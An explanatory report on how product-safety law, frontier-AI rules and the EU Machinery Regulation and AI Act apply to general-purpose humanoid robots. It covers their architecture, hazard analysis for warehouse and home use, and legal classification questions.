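# Applying Frontier AI Rules to Humanoid Robots: What Regulators Would Need to Evaluate

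## How humanoid robots work and which two kinds of rules apply to them

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, with arms, a torso and usually legs, and can work in places designed for people. Factories have used robots for decades, but nearly all of them repeat one programmed task. A general-purpose humanoid robot does many tasks. Someone tells it what to do in ordinary words, and AI models work out the movements.

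Two kinds of rules apply to humanoid robots. Product-safety law has long covered machinery of every sort, and in the last few years lawmakers have added rules for the most capable AI models, the kind of software these robots increasingly run on. A regulator or independent assessor deciding whether a robot may work in a warehouse or a home needs to know which of the newer requirements carry over to robots, which need changing and which fail to address the danger. This depends a good deal on how the robot works inside.

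### From an instruction to a movement

Current designs commonly use several layers of software. At the top, a reasoning model (a language-and-vision model) plans the task, talks to people and calls the action model. The action model, a learned model called a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Below it, a low-level motion controller keeps the robot upright and drives the joints. Designers add the reasoning model because action models do badly alone on long jobs. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey of the field, that an action model by itself cannot consistently track progress, adjust a plan when the surroundings change or recover from a failure.

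Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026, follows this pattern. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a family of three models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the reasoning model (ER stands for embodied reasoning). The large action model shares the family's name, and On-Device 2 is a smaller action model that runs on the robot's own computer, for places where the network is slow or absent. Any developer can use the reasoning model, but only early partners can use the action models. In one demonstration, a person tells Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American firm Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

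Judging by what Google DeepMind has published about each model, the process starts with the reasoning model, which takes in the request and video from the robot's cameras and outputs only text. That text can include a plan (go to the table, take hold of the can, carry it over, place it) and calls to other programs. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that a developer registers the action model, or a navigation program, as a "tool" that the reasoning model can call when a step needs it. While the robot moves, the reasoning model keeps processing the video to estimate whether the step is finished. In Google's tests, ER 2 put video frames into the right one of five bands of progress only 57.4% of the time. It picked out key moments, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size would be harmless in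 some tasks but could be dangerous when the robot is pouring hot water.

Each step then goes to the action model as a short instruction. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card (a developer's short published account of a model and its limits), the on-board version also takes in camera images and readings of the robot's own joint positions. It outputs a series of numbers whose meaning varies from robot to robot. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, ran Gemini Robotics On-Device on a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. Each output gave target angles for the arm and hand joints, plus a speed and heading for the legs, covering the next 1.6 seconds. The robot carried out all of these commands before the model issued more. A person walking briskly, at 1.5 metres a second, covers 2.4 metres in that time, so something other than the action model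 has to react when anyone steps in the way.

On the G1, a separate controller turned these targets into commands for every joint while keeping the robot balanced. Engineers had also trained this controller, using reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward), so even the lowest layer is not a hand-written program that a machinery inspector could read line by line. Chen and colleagues warn that the same output from the action model can produce different physical results, depending on delays, how the joints give under load and what the robot touches. The layers may be divided differently on Apollo 2, since Parada describes the large action model as controlling the whole body.

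A safety function is a machine function meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as stopping when a person comes near. Engineers call it safety-rated when a recognised method has shown that it works with a stated reliability. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. But the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbid customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read literally, this seems to cover most places where a heavy robot would walk among people.

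For On-Device 2, Google DeepMind recommends combining several protections: a reasoning model to judge what is dangerous, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and manage balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. An assessor should probably treat the reasoning model's ability to halt the robot as additional protection and look for a lower-level, safety-rated stop.

### Where humanoids work in late 2026

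Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast, but most of the robots are not yet doing warehouse work or housework. More than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Over 60% of them went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13%, and warehousing and logistics took 5%, or roughly 1,100 robots worldwide. More than 38,000 had shipped by the end of the first nine months, with most of the recent growth in parks, shops and other public places, according to later Counterpoint figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

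American warehouses are mostly still planning trials. Starting in 2027, the logistics company GXO and Apptronik will test Apollo robots at picking, packing, sorting and moving containers, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If the robots meet agreed targets for safety and performance, the companies could roll out up to 1,000 over four years.

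Chinese makers are further along. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that Galbot has humanoids in shops, warehouses and pharmaceutical operations. AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, has robots on a factory line that tell good products from faulty ones. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot's first workstation took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks. Even the shorter setup covers only one job at one station, and a buyer who hears "general-purpose" might expect less preparation.

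How much a robot does unaided depends heavily on how well people have prepared its surroundings. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots were handling objects commercially mostly at controlled sites and on simple tasks. The best cases were non-humanoid robots such as Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods in a zone without people. A humanoid from the American maker Figure sorted packages for an hour in an unedited video, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Rivière and Denain rated that as validated only in the laboratory. Among household tasks, folding laundry and tidying were closest to real use, while cooking was far off. They caution against assuming that a robot can manage new objects or rooms unless someone has tested exactly that.

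Some of the February ratings are probably too low after ten months, because the field moves quickly. Chen and colleagues brought their G1 close to a 100% success rate on three tabletop tasks after two rounds of practice, with 100 attempts per task in each round. But the robot had practiced those tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen. As The Next Web notes in *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google DeepMind's own figures show that even robots running Gemini Robotics 2 are slow and clumsy at the most delicate work.

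The home robots on offer openly rely on remote human help. On its product page, *NEO*, the American company 1X advertises a humanoid with "basic autonomy for early owners" and United States deliveries starting in 2026. For complex tasks the robot has not learned, a 1X employee can supervise it remotely at scheduled times. Notebookcheck gives a price of at least $20,000 and a weight of just under 30 kg, and cautions that people may still end up doing some of the advertised chores. An assessor of such a product has to consider two controllers, the software and a stranger working remotely, and the owner may not always know which one is operating the robot.

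### Safe for a purpose, or dangerous in anyone's hands

Under product-safety law, an assessor asks whether a finished product is safe for its intended use, usually with some allowance for foreseeable misuse. The assessment therefore starts from the robot's conditions of use, which are the places, tasks, people, loads and speeds that the assessment covers. The maker looks for hazards under those conditions, designs them out or guards against them, and then has to show that the product meets the legal requirements before selling it. This last step is called conformity assessment. The maker can sometimes do it alone, but in other cases an independent body must do it. In the European Union, the independent bodies authorised to do this are called notified bodies.

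Much of the detail is in technical standards. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, EU law presumes that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so the maker does not have to argue each point separately. If no standard fits, or the system is complicated, the maker can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions of use.

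Frontier AI law applies before anyone has chosen a use for the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models, and lawmakers usually identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them. One model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a robot's tasks, so a list of intended uses would be of little help to a regulator. The regulator considers what the model could do in anyone's hands, such as help to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The duties fall on the model's developer, who may have to publish a safety framework, test for severe risks and report incidents. Meeting these duties does not certify the model as safe for any particular job.

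The European Union's AI Act has elements of both approaches. Its rules for high-risk AI systems work much like product law, setting strict requirements for AI based on its use or its role in safety. Separate rules for general-purpose AI models place duties on the developers of models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. A single robot can contain both kinds of software.

### Why a general-purpose robot strains both

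The first difficulty for product-safety law is the conditions of use. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises a model that can complete tasks it was not trained on. This ability is the selling point of a general-purpose robot, but it also means that the maker cannot test every task before sale. The maker can still restrict the robot to certain places and loads, and an assessor can insist on such limits, but each one removes some of what the customer is paying for.

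The product may also change after the assessment. Chen and colleagues adapted a Google model without access to its inner workings. They sent recordings of the robot's behaviour to Google's fine-tuning service and received an adjusted model, which did better and also showed behaviours that were absent from the human demonstrations. An assessor who had approved the earlier version would now face a robot that behaves differently, and the firm that adapted it could not inspect the model to explain the difference. A reasoning model in the cloud could change without anyone touching the robot.

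Responsibility for a deployed system is also split among many parties, which MLex says include AI developers, robot makers, chip suppliers, infrastructure operators and platform companies. It reports that speakers at a Singapore summit in May 2026 favoured continuous testing and monitoring over relying on one-time certification alone. The chief technology officer of Grab, which is piloting delivery robots in Singapore, described testing the robots in simulation and then in small numbers before running hundreds. That is sensible engineering, but it does not settle who would have the power to order the robots to stop.

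Frontier AI law has nearly the opposite weakness, because its tests concern the model. The most likely injuries, such as those from a fall, a trapped finger or a dropped load, come from the model, the controller and the body together. Most would involve neither malice nor exceptional capability. MLex observes that most existing AI frameworks deal with online harms and model outputs. That describes content rules better than frontier-model duties, which do concern physical catastrophe, but neither helps much with a robot that misjudges a step.

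The model that moves the limbs may also be too small to count as a frontier model. On-Device 2 descends from Gemma, Google's family of compact models. Google DeepMind notes in the model card that it carries little of the usual risk of harmful content because it produces movements and no text. The card does not cover the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control, because the evaluations mainly involved stationary two-armed robots. A company that put this model in a walking humanoid would have to produce evidence about those risks itself.

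The opposing case has become stronger this year. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled simulated robot arms from camera images with no training for those tasks. Its average success rate across 42 tasks was 22.48%, against 19.34% for the best specially trained action model tested. Both rates are low, and the general model is slow and expensive to run this way. Still, a frontier model not sold as robot software can now do part of an action model's job. A machinery assessor would see that ability only after someone had built it into a product, whereas a developer testing a model for severe risks could look for it before release.

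### A robot to follow through the rules

An invented robot makes these problems easier to follow. It stands 1.7 m tall and weighs 70 kg, about the size of an adult and more than twice the weight of 1X's home robot. Its action model runs on board, while its reasoning model belongs to another company and runs in the cloud. This arrangement has real precedents. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for understanding tasks and tracking plans. The maker of the invented robot sells a warehouse version and a home version.

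Suppose someone tells the robot to put a box on the bottom shelf while another person is kneeling beside it. In a warehouse that person is probably a trained adult, but in a home it may be a two-year-old. The reasoning model may not detect the person, or may detect them too late because the connection is slow. The action model may already be partway through a movement. The controller may then follow its targets perfectly and bring the box down on a hand. The maker sold the robot and is responsible for it as a product. The reasoning model's developer may have met every frontier-model duty, and tested the model at length for whether it could help someone make biological weapons, without ever seeing the robot.

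## Setting out where the robot will work and what could go wrong

An assessor can't learn much from test results without knowing what the robot is for. Suppose the robot brings a box down on the hand of someone kneeling at a shelf. If the maker sold the robot for work beside people, its design should have prevented the injury. If the instructions tell owners to keep people away, the assessor still has to ask whether it was predictable that someone would be kneeling there.

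### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, the maker first determines the machine's limits, which include its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of the possible injury, and decides whether the risk needs reducing. If it does, the maker follows a fixed order, designing the hazard out if possible, then adding protective measures against what is left, and only then warning users about any remaining risk.

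Intended use follows the instructions, while reasonably foreseeable misuse departs from them in a way that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". A maker therefore cannot avoid responsibility by listing only a few uses in the manual. The regulation also requires makers to design machines to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.

An engineer can easily list the intended use and likely misuses of a bench saw, but a robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no finite task list, and parts of the regulation are hard to apply to it. The regulation defines machinery mainly as linked parts joined "for a specific application". If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not cause actions beyond its "defined task and movement space". It is hard to see how a maker could define that space for a general-purpose robot.

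Operating conditions are easier to define for other kinds of autonomous machine. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that self-driving cars have a defined domain because they usually stay on roads. Engineers call this an operational design domain, which is much like conditions of use. By contrast, *ARGOS* (2026), which proposes software that derives safety requirements from each instruction, describes a household robot's domain as "effectively infinite".

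Misuse is just as open-ended. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a range that runs from a user testing whether the robot will obey a mildly unsafe request to an attacker writing instructions meant to cause damage. In between, ordinary users may accidentally trigger unsafe behaviour that the designers never anticipated. Much of this misuse seems readily predictable in the legal sense. For example, somebody will ask the robot to hold a baby, and a child will ask it for a ride. An assessor could probably collect most of the common requests by watching the first few hundred users.

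### Putting limits on a general-purpose robot

The most familiar way to limit a robot is to approve a list of tasks. This makes a robot only slightly less useful in a warehouse, where the operator may only want it to move containers between a conveyor and some shelves, but much less useful in a home, where the chores vary from day to day.

A task list also gives less assurance than it appears to, because the same task can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge, so the robot can pull the pitcher to the floor without touching it. Hazards can also carry over from one approved task to the next. In another of the paper's examples, a robot wipes up paint,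 is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and later uses the same cloth on a light-coloured chair.

Software could instead vet each task when someone requests it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, a system in which a language model fills in a 12-cell table before the robot moves. The cells cover four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential) for each of the task, the environment and the user. The model also records any missing information and whether it is critical to the decision. This leaves the robot more useful than a fixed list would, but the assessor then has to judge the language model's hazard analysis, which is roughly the problem the list was meant to avoid.

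Physical limits, by contrast, hold for every task. A maker can cap force, speed, payload and reach, and an assessor can measure all four without knowing what the owner will ask for. 1X's page for its NEO home robot lists a carrying capacity of 55 pounds (25 kg), a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second and a hand speed of up to 8 metres a second. Capping hand speed well below that would make many chores slower. A lower payload limit would rule out moving furniture, and a shorter reach would prevent the robot from getting things from the top shelf.

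These caps do not address hazards that involve no force. Sinha and colleagues mention handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leaving a blanket on a space heater, and mixing bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. A mug of tea weighs only a few hundred grams, so no useful payload limit would exclude it. Limits on the arms also do little to soften the fall of a 70 kg robot.

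A maker can also restrict where the robot goes, what it handles and who may be nearby. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive has said that NEO cannot pick up things that are hot, sharp or too heavy, and owners can bar it from parts of the home. Such restrictions are sensible, but they make the robot less useful. A robot that cannot handle hot or sharp things can do little cooking, and one that must stay out of any room with a child in it might be usable only while the children are at school.

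Restrictions like these are only as reliable as their enforcement. A locked door works even if the robot misreads its surroundings, but a rule about children works only if the robot detects the child. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that works out no-go areas for a four-legged robot from camera images. CORE's failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, and the robot did not cross boundaries that were placed correctly.

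Finally, a regulator can widen permission in stages, starting with a few sites or tasks and adding more as evidence comes in. GXO's planned warehouse trials follow this pattern, with a larger rollout only if the robots meet agreed targets. Home use is also starting small. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a Tau Robotics pilot, open to 1,000 San Francisco households, in which humanoids vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash for $30 an hour.

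Staging takes time, and early customers pay for abilities they cannot use yet. It fails if the next stage differs from the last in some way that matters. An assessor would learn very little about a house with a toddler from a thousand hours without incident in adult-only flats. Even skill at simple chores does not yet transfer reliably between homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Failing to fold a towel is harmless, but a 44% failure rate on these chores is a poor basis for letting the robots handle hot pans.

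An assessor will want to combine physical limits, restrictions on places and people, and a task list. Physical limits seem the best foundation because they do not depend on the robot understanding anything, provided that something other than the learned models enforces them. Restrictions on places and people come next, and the task list can then be fairly loose within those bounds. Each limit also needs a safe response for when the robot reaches it. Stopping immediately is often right for a fixed arm, but Tsai and colleagues note that a robot that abandons a task while carrying a full container still has to put the container down.

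### The IEEE study group's proposed classes

With standard classes of robots, a regulator would not have to set these limits afresh for every model. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), published in September 2025, presents proposals for such classes from a study group of the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards. The group declined to define "humanoid" because a precise test, such as having two legs or a head, would exclude robots that raise the same problems, while a loose one would include almost anything. It recommended classifying all robots by the same features and then placing humanoids within that classification.

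The proposal sorts features into physical capabilities, behaviour and application, and scores most of them from 0 to 4 or 5. For locomotion, a robot bolted to the floor scores 0 and one that balances by taking steps scores 3. For contact with people, a robot scores 0 if it is fully separated from them, 2 if it deals with trained people, 3 if it deals with untrained people, and 4 if it deals with vulnerable groups such as children, older people and patients. Another scale covers what happens in an emergency stop or a loss of power. At level 0 the power cuts out, and at level 4 the robot always moves so that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby. A separate scale, specific to humanoids, covers why the robot has a human form, for example to work in places built for people.

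The two versions of the invented robot would get the same scores for their bodies. On the scale for people, the warehouse version would score 2 and the home version would score 4, unless its maker somehow excluded children and frail adults. This difference gives an assessor a clear reason to reject warehouse evidence as proof that the robot is safe at home.

Other parts fit less well. The scale for learning jumps from robots with conventionally controlled movements and a pre-trained planner to robots that keep learning while they work. The invented robot falls between the two, because it uses learned models throughout but they change only when someone updates them. In describing residential use, the group also assumes that the tasks may stay constant, which is doubtful for a robot marketed as versatile. The levels are only examples, though, and the group invited readers to join a committee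 that would write the actual standard.

The group's risk table for different uses is harder to accept. It lists privacy, overreliance and functional limits in cluttered rooms as the main risks of general home assistants, but not physical safety. Yet elsewhere Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid of more than 60 kg could fall and trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person. This may be because the table has separate rows for childcare and elder care, but general home assistants will also be used in homes with children and grandparents.

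### Which risks a product assessor can test

Perlo and colleagues offer a much broader list of what could go wrong with AI that acts in the physical world. They divide the risks into four groups:

- **Physical:** accidental harm, and deliberate harm by people who misuse or manipulate the robot.
- **Informational:** violations of privacy, and false information given to users.
- **Economic:** lost jobs, greater inequality and concentration of power among those who own the robots.
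- **Social:** bias, unclear responsibility, lack of transparency, unhealthy attachment to robots and wider changes to how people live.

Product assessors are well suited to testing for accidental harm, since they can drop loads, push the robot over and put dummies in its way. They can only partly test for deliberate harm, because a laboratory can try known ways of tricking the robot into dangerous actions but can't predict what a determined attacker will invent. For privacy, assessors can check what the robot records and where the data goes, but whether a guest has agreed to the recording is a matter of data-protection law.

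A safety test should check for bias in how the robot detects people. If it detects adults more reliably than children, or people standing more reliably than people in wheelchairs, the people it misses are more likely to get hurt. An assessor can measure these differences, and can also test part of transparency, for instance by checking whether bystanders can tell what the robot is about to do. Assessing whether people become attached to the robot would require studies of real households over months or years, and 1X already markets NEO as a companion as well as a cleaner.

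Product testing cannot address job losses, inequality or concentrated power. Perlo and colleagues observe that these economic risks may come from robots working too well. A warehouse robot that passed every safety test would probably displace more workers than one that often fell. Governments would have to deal with this through employment, tax and competition policy, and refusing a safety certificate because of it would confuse a safety decision with an economic one. Perlo and colleagues found a significant lack of governance frameworks for all three economic risks, and they accept that benchmarks will not address every risk, particularly socioeconomic ones. They also propose mandatory certification before deployment.

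The research available to assessors is uneven too. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social effects.

### Hazards in the warehouse and in the home

If the invented robot first works in a warehouse with trained staff, a short hazard list might look like this. The severity ratings are rough judgements of the worst plausible injury, and testing could change them.

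| Hazard in the warehouse | Severity | People at risk | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls while walking or carrying | Serious: fracture or head injury | Workers within about two metres | Separate walking lanes, level floors, a controlled way of going down |
| A box comes down on a hand or falls from a shelf | Serious: crushed fingers or head injury | Anyone kneeling or reaching nearby | Safety-rated detection of people, limits on weight and shelf height |
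| An arm hits or traps someone | Moderate to serious: bruise or fracture | Co-workers and maintenance staff | Limits on force and speed, covered joints |
| The robot steps in front of a forklift truck | Possibly fatal | The driver and people on foot | Separate routes, a stop signal shared with the trucks |
| The cloud connection fails during a lift | Depends on the load | Workers beside the robot | On-board software that sets the load down without the cloud |

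The home version has the same body and the same models. The household includes a two-year-old, and a grandparent visits at weekends.

| Hazard in the home | Severity | People at risk | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls on someone | Possibly fatal for a small child or frail adult | Children on the floor, older people | A lighter and softer body, no operation near small children |
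| The robot falls on the stairs | Possibly fatal | Anyone lower down | A physical barrier, or use on one floor only |
| Hot liquid spills | Serious: severe burns | Children at knee height, the person receiving the drink | No hot liquids, or closed containers at low speed |
| A joint or hand traps fingers | Moderate to serious | Children who grab or hug the robot | Covered joints, limits on grip force |
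| The robot hands over or leaves out something dangerous | Possibly fatal: choking, poisoning or fire | Infants, people with allergies, the whole household | Banned objects, an adult's confirmation, tests of judgement |
| The robot obeys a child or a visitor | Varies with the request | Everyone in the home | Adult authorisation for risky tasks |

Children raise several of the home ratings. A laundry basket the robot is carrying can hide a small child from its cameras, and a toddler may not move out of the way. When the European Commission decides which categories of machine need stricter assessment, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires it to consider the severity and reversibility of the harm, the number of people affected, how often and how long people are near the hazard, and their chances of avoiding it. A home has fewer people than a warehouse but rates worse on nearly all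 the other factors.

Warning users about the remaining risk, the last of the legal remedies, is less effective when a home has visitors. A warehouse can train its staff and turn away anyone without a badge, but a visiting grandparent will not have read the manual, and a neighbour's child may not be able to read it. If the warehouse version relies on training to control a risk, the home version therefore needs a design change or a protective device instead.

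A humanoid robot is harder to stop safely on stairs than on a level floor. Prather and Keller note that a humanoid may not be in a safe state even with every joint braked and the power off, because the locked pose may be unstable. On a level warehouse floor, the operator can at least keep the space around the robot clear. On a staircase, the robot may fall several metres, and people use the same narrow route.

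Nearly every disturbance matters when a robot is carrying hot liquid. Tsai and colleagues consider a household robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog. If a chair moves into its path, it should go round or stop. If a new task arrives, it must put the drink down first. If someone orders it to go dangerously fast, it should slow down or refuse, and if the floor is more slippery than expected, it should compensate or stop. A warehouse robot carrying a sealed box of the same weight faces all these events too, but a small jolt that does no harm there could spill the drink in a home and permanently scar a child.

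Based on this list, a cautious assessor might allow the warehouse version to move boxes in marked lanes, subject to testing. The home version would at first be limited to one floor, kept away from hot liquids and cleaning chemicals, and not allowed to operate while the two-year-old is in the room. These limits would leave the parents with little help, though they might want it more than most people.

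## Classifying the robot under European law

European law has no category for humanoid robots, so an assessor has to classify the robot under the general categories for machines and AI systems. The classification determines which AI requirements the robot has to meet and whether the maker may approve its own robot or must take it to a notified body. If the maker can approve it alone, the robot might go on sale without an independent assessment.

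### Whether the robot counts as machinery

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. The warehouse version of the invented robot is almost certainly machinery. A maker might argue that a robot sold for many tasks lacks the "specific application" the definition requires, and is therefore only partly completed machinery, which has to meet fewer requirements. But that category is for assemblies intended only for building into other machines or equipment, and a humanoid is ready to work out of the box. The recitals (the opening paragraphs that give a law's reasons) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) also show that lawmakers had similar machines in mind, since they mention machines that learn new actions, move around and work in unstructured environments.

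The home version is harder to classify. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. The recitals give a Wi-Fi washing machine as an example. The home robot reaches its reasoning model over a wireless connection, so it is probably radio equipment. It is unclear whether it is also a household appliance, because the regulation does not define the term. A maker could point out that the robot cleans and does laundry, as appliances do. However, the robot also walks around the home and could fall on a child, a hazard that a washing machine does not pose.

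The classification affects how strictly the robot is checked. Under the radio equipment rules, a maker can assess a product's safety itself and need not involve a notified body or follow harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The home robot could therefore get a lighter check than the warehouse version, even though its hazards are worse. This seems unintended, since the exclusion suits ordinary appliances. The Commission could prevent it by stating that a walking robot of this size is not a household appliance. If the home version is machinery, it goes through the same steps as the warehouse version.

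### When a notified body has to check it

Makers assess most machines themselves, but a notified body must assess six categories listed in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. These include vehicle servicing lifts, cartridge-operated fixing tools and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The recitals extend this requirement to a self-evolving safety system built into a machine, even if the maker does not sell it separately. If the maker buys a component that a notified body has already assessed, the whole machine does not need a new certificate just because it contains that component.

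A humanoid needs a notified body only if it contains a learned system that performs a safety function and counts as self-evolving, because Annex I does not list robots as a category.

The action model's purpose is to move boxes or fold towels, so it does not seem to perform a safety function. A camera system that recognises people and stops the arms clearly does. The maker could replace the camera system with a conventional laser scanner. On a robot bolted to the floor, this would probably keep machine learning out of the safety function.

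This is harder with a robot that balances, because a 70 kg humanoid has to stay upright while it stops or it may fall on the person it stopped for. If engineers trained the balance controller by reinforcement learning, as they did for the Unitree G1 that Chen and colleagues used, a learned system helps perform the stop no matter which sensor triggers it. A maker could avoid this by writing the controller by hand or by using a wheeled base that stays upright without power. Either would probably make the robot easier to assess, so the rule at least gives makers a reason to choose a sensible design.

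### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving" either. The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning while it works. The hypothetical robot's models are frozen, meaning they were trained before sale and change only when someone installs an update.

On the narrow reading, a frozen model is not self-evolving because it does not change by itself. This is the more natural meaning of the words, and it fits a recital that exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from compulsory outside assessment. The rules on risk assessment also support this reading. A passage quoted by IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on CE marking (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements), requires makers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life. That requirement hardly applies to a model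 that cannot change after sale.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, that a system is self-evolving if it learned its behaviour and can respond to new patterns, even if it no longer learns. This would cover a pre-trained network that detects anomalies and a reinforcement-learning controller frozen after training. Intertek sells the testing that its reading would require, and it appeals to "expert interpretations" without naming any.

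The recitals support the broad reading better than Intertek does. They justify compulsory assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of self-evolving systems, and a frozen model in a humanoid can have all four characteristics. The exemption for software that cannot learn also requires that the software be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which poorly describes a neural network trained on a huge number of examples. The narrow reading would also leave the category almost empty. Intertek notes that only a small share of deployed systems learn during operation, and a cautious maker would be unlikely to use one for a safety function.

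Updates make the distinction even harder to draw. Suppose the maker retrains the balance controller every month on recordings from all its robots and sends out the new version. Each version is frozen, but by December the robot behaves differently from the one a notified body examined in January. Strictly speaking, the robot did not evolve by itself, because the maker's engineers caused the change, but a person standing next to it is exposed to the same changed behaviour either way.

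Official help may be limited. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), held in April 2025, record plans for a guide to the regulation by 20 January 2027. The guide can offer examples and good practice, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. By then, notified bodies had set up a working group on AI safety features. A representative of the European standards organisations knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines used AI-based safety systems.

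The wording supports the narrow reading, but the stated reasons support the broad one. Until this is settled, going to a notified body is less risky for a maker, because an unnecessary assessment takes time and money, while skipping a compulsory one could mean that every robot sold is on the market illegally. The broad reading also seems better for safety, since freezing a model does not make it easier to inspect.

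### How the July 2026 law changed the AI Act's role

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B laws, those requirements apply only through the product law itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, with effect from 27 July 2026.

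For high-risk AI systems in machinery, only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly:

- **Article 6(1)** determines whether the AI system is high-risk.
- **Article 60a** lets a member state allow trials in real conditions.
- **Articles 102 to 112** mostly amend other laws and deal with transition and review.
- **Articles 57 to 59**, on supervised test programmes known as regulatory sandboxes, apply only once machinery law contains the high-risk requirements.

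Article 60a could be useful for a staged warehouse trial. The maker and the national authority would agree on a testing plan and then check the robot against the Act's high-risk requirements before sale. But this is possible only if the member state has chosen to adopt a framework for such trials and has notified the Commission.

The new law requires the Commission to add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. Either of those two can block a delegated act within two months, or four if it extends the period. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

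EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body concerned with occupational risks, reports that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. In the meantime, if a maker follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act, its high-risk AI is presumed to meet the machinery requirements, as it would be under machinery standards, although neither kind of standard would settle how a humanoid should fall.

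National authorities will supervise the robot under these rules. The EU's AI Office normally supervises an AI system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, but the new law makes an exception for regulated products such as machinery. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has separate duties under the Act, whatever the robot's classification.

### Applying the safety-component tests

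Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the regulated product itself, and if product law requires a third party to assess the product. The 2026 law rewrote the part about safety components.

Under Article 3(14), a component now qualifies as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety", or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of such things as convenience, automation and user assistance. Under Article 6(1b), however, an AI system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

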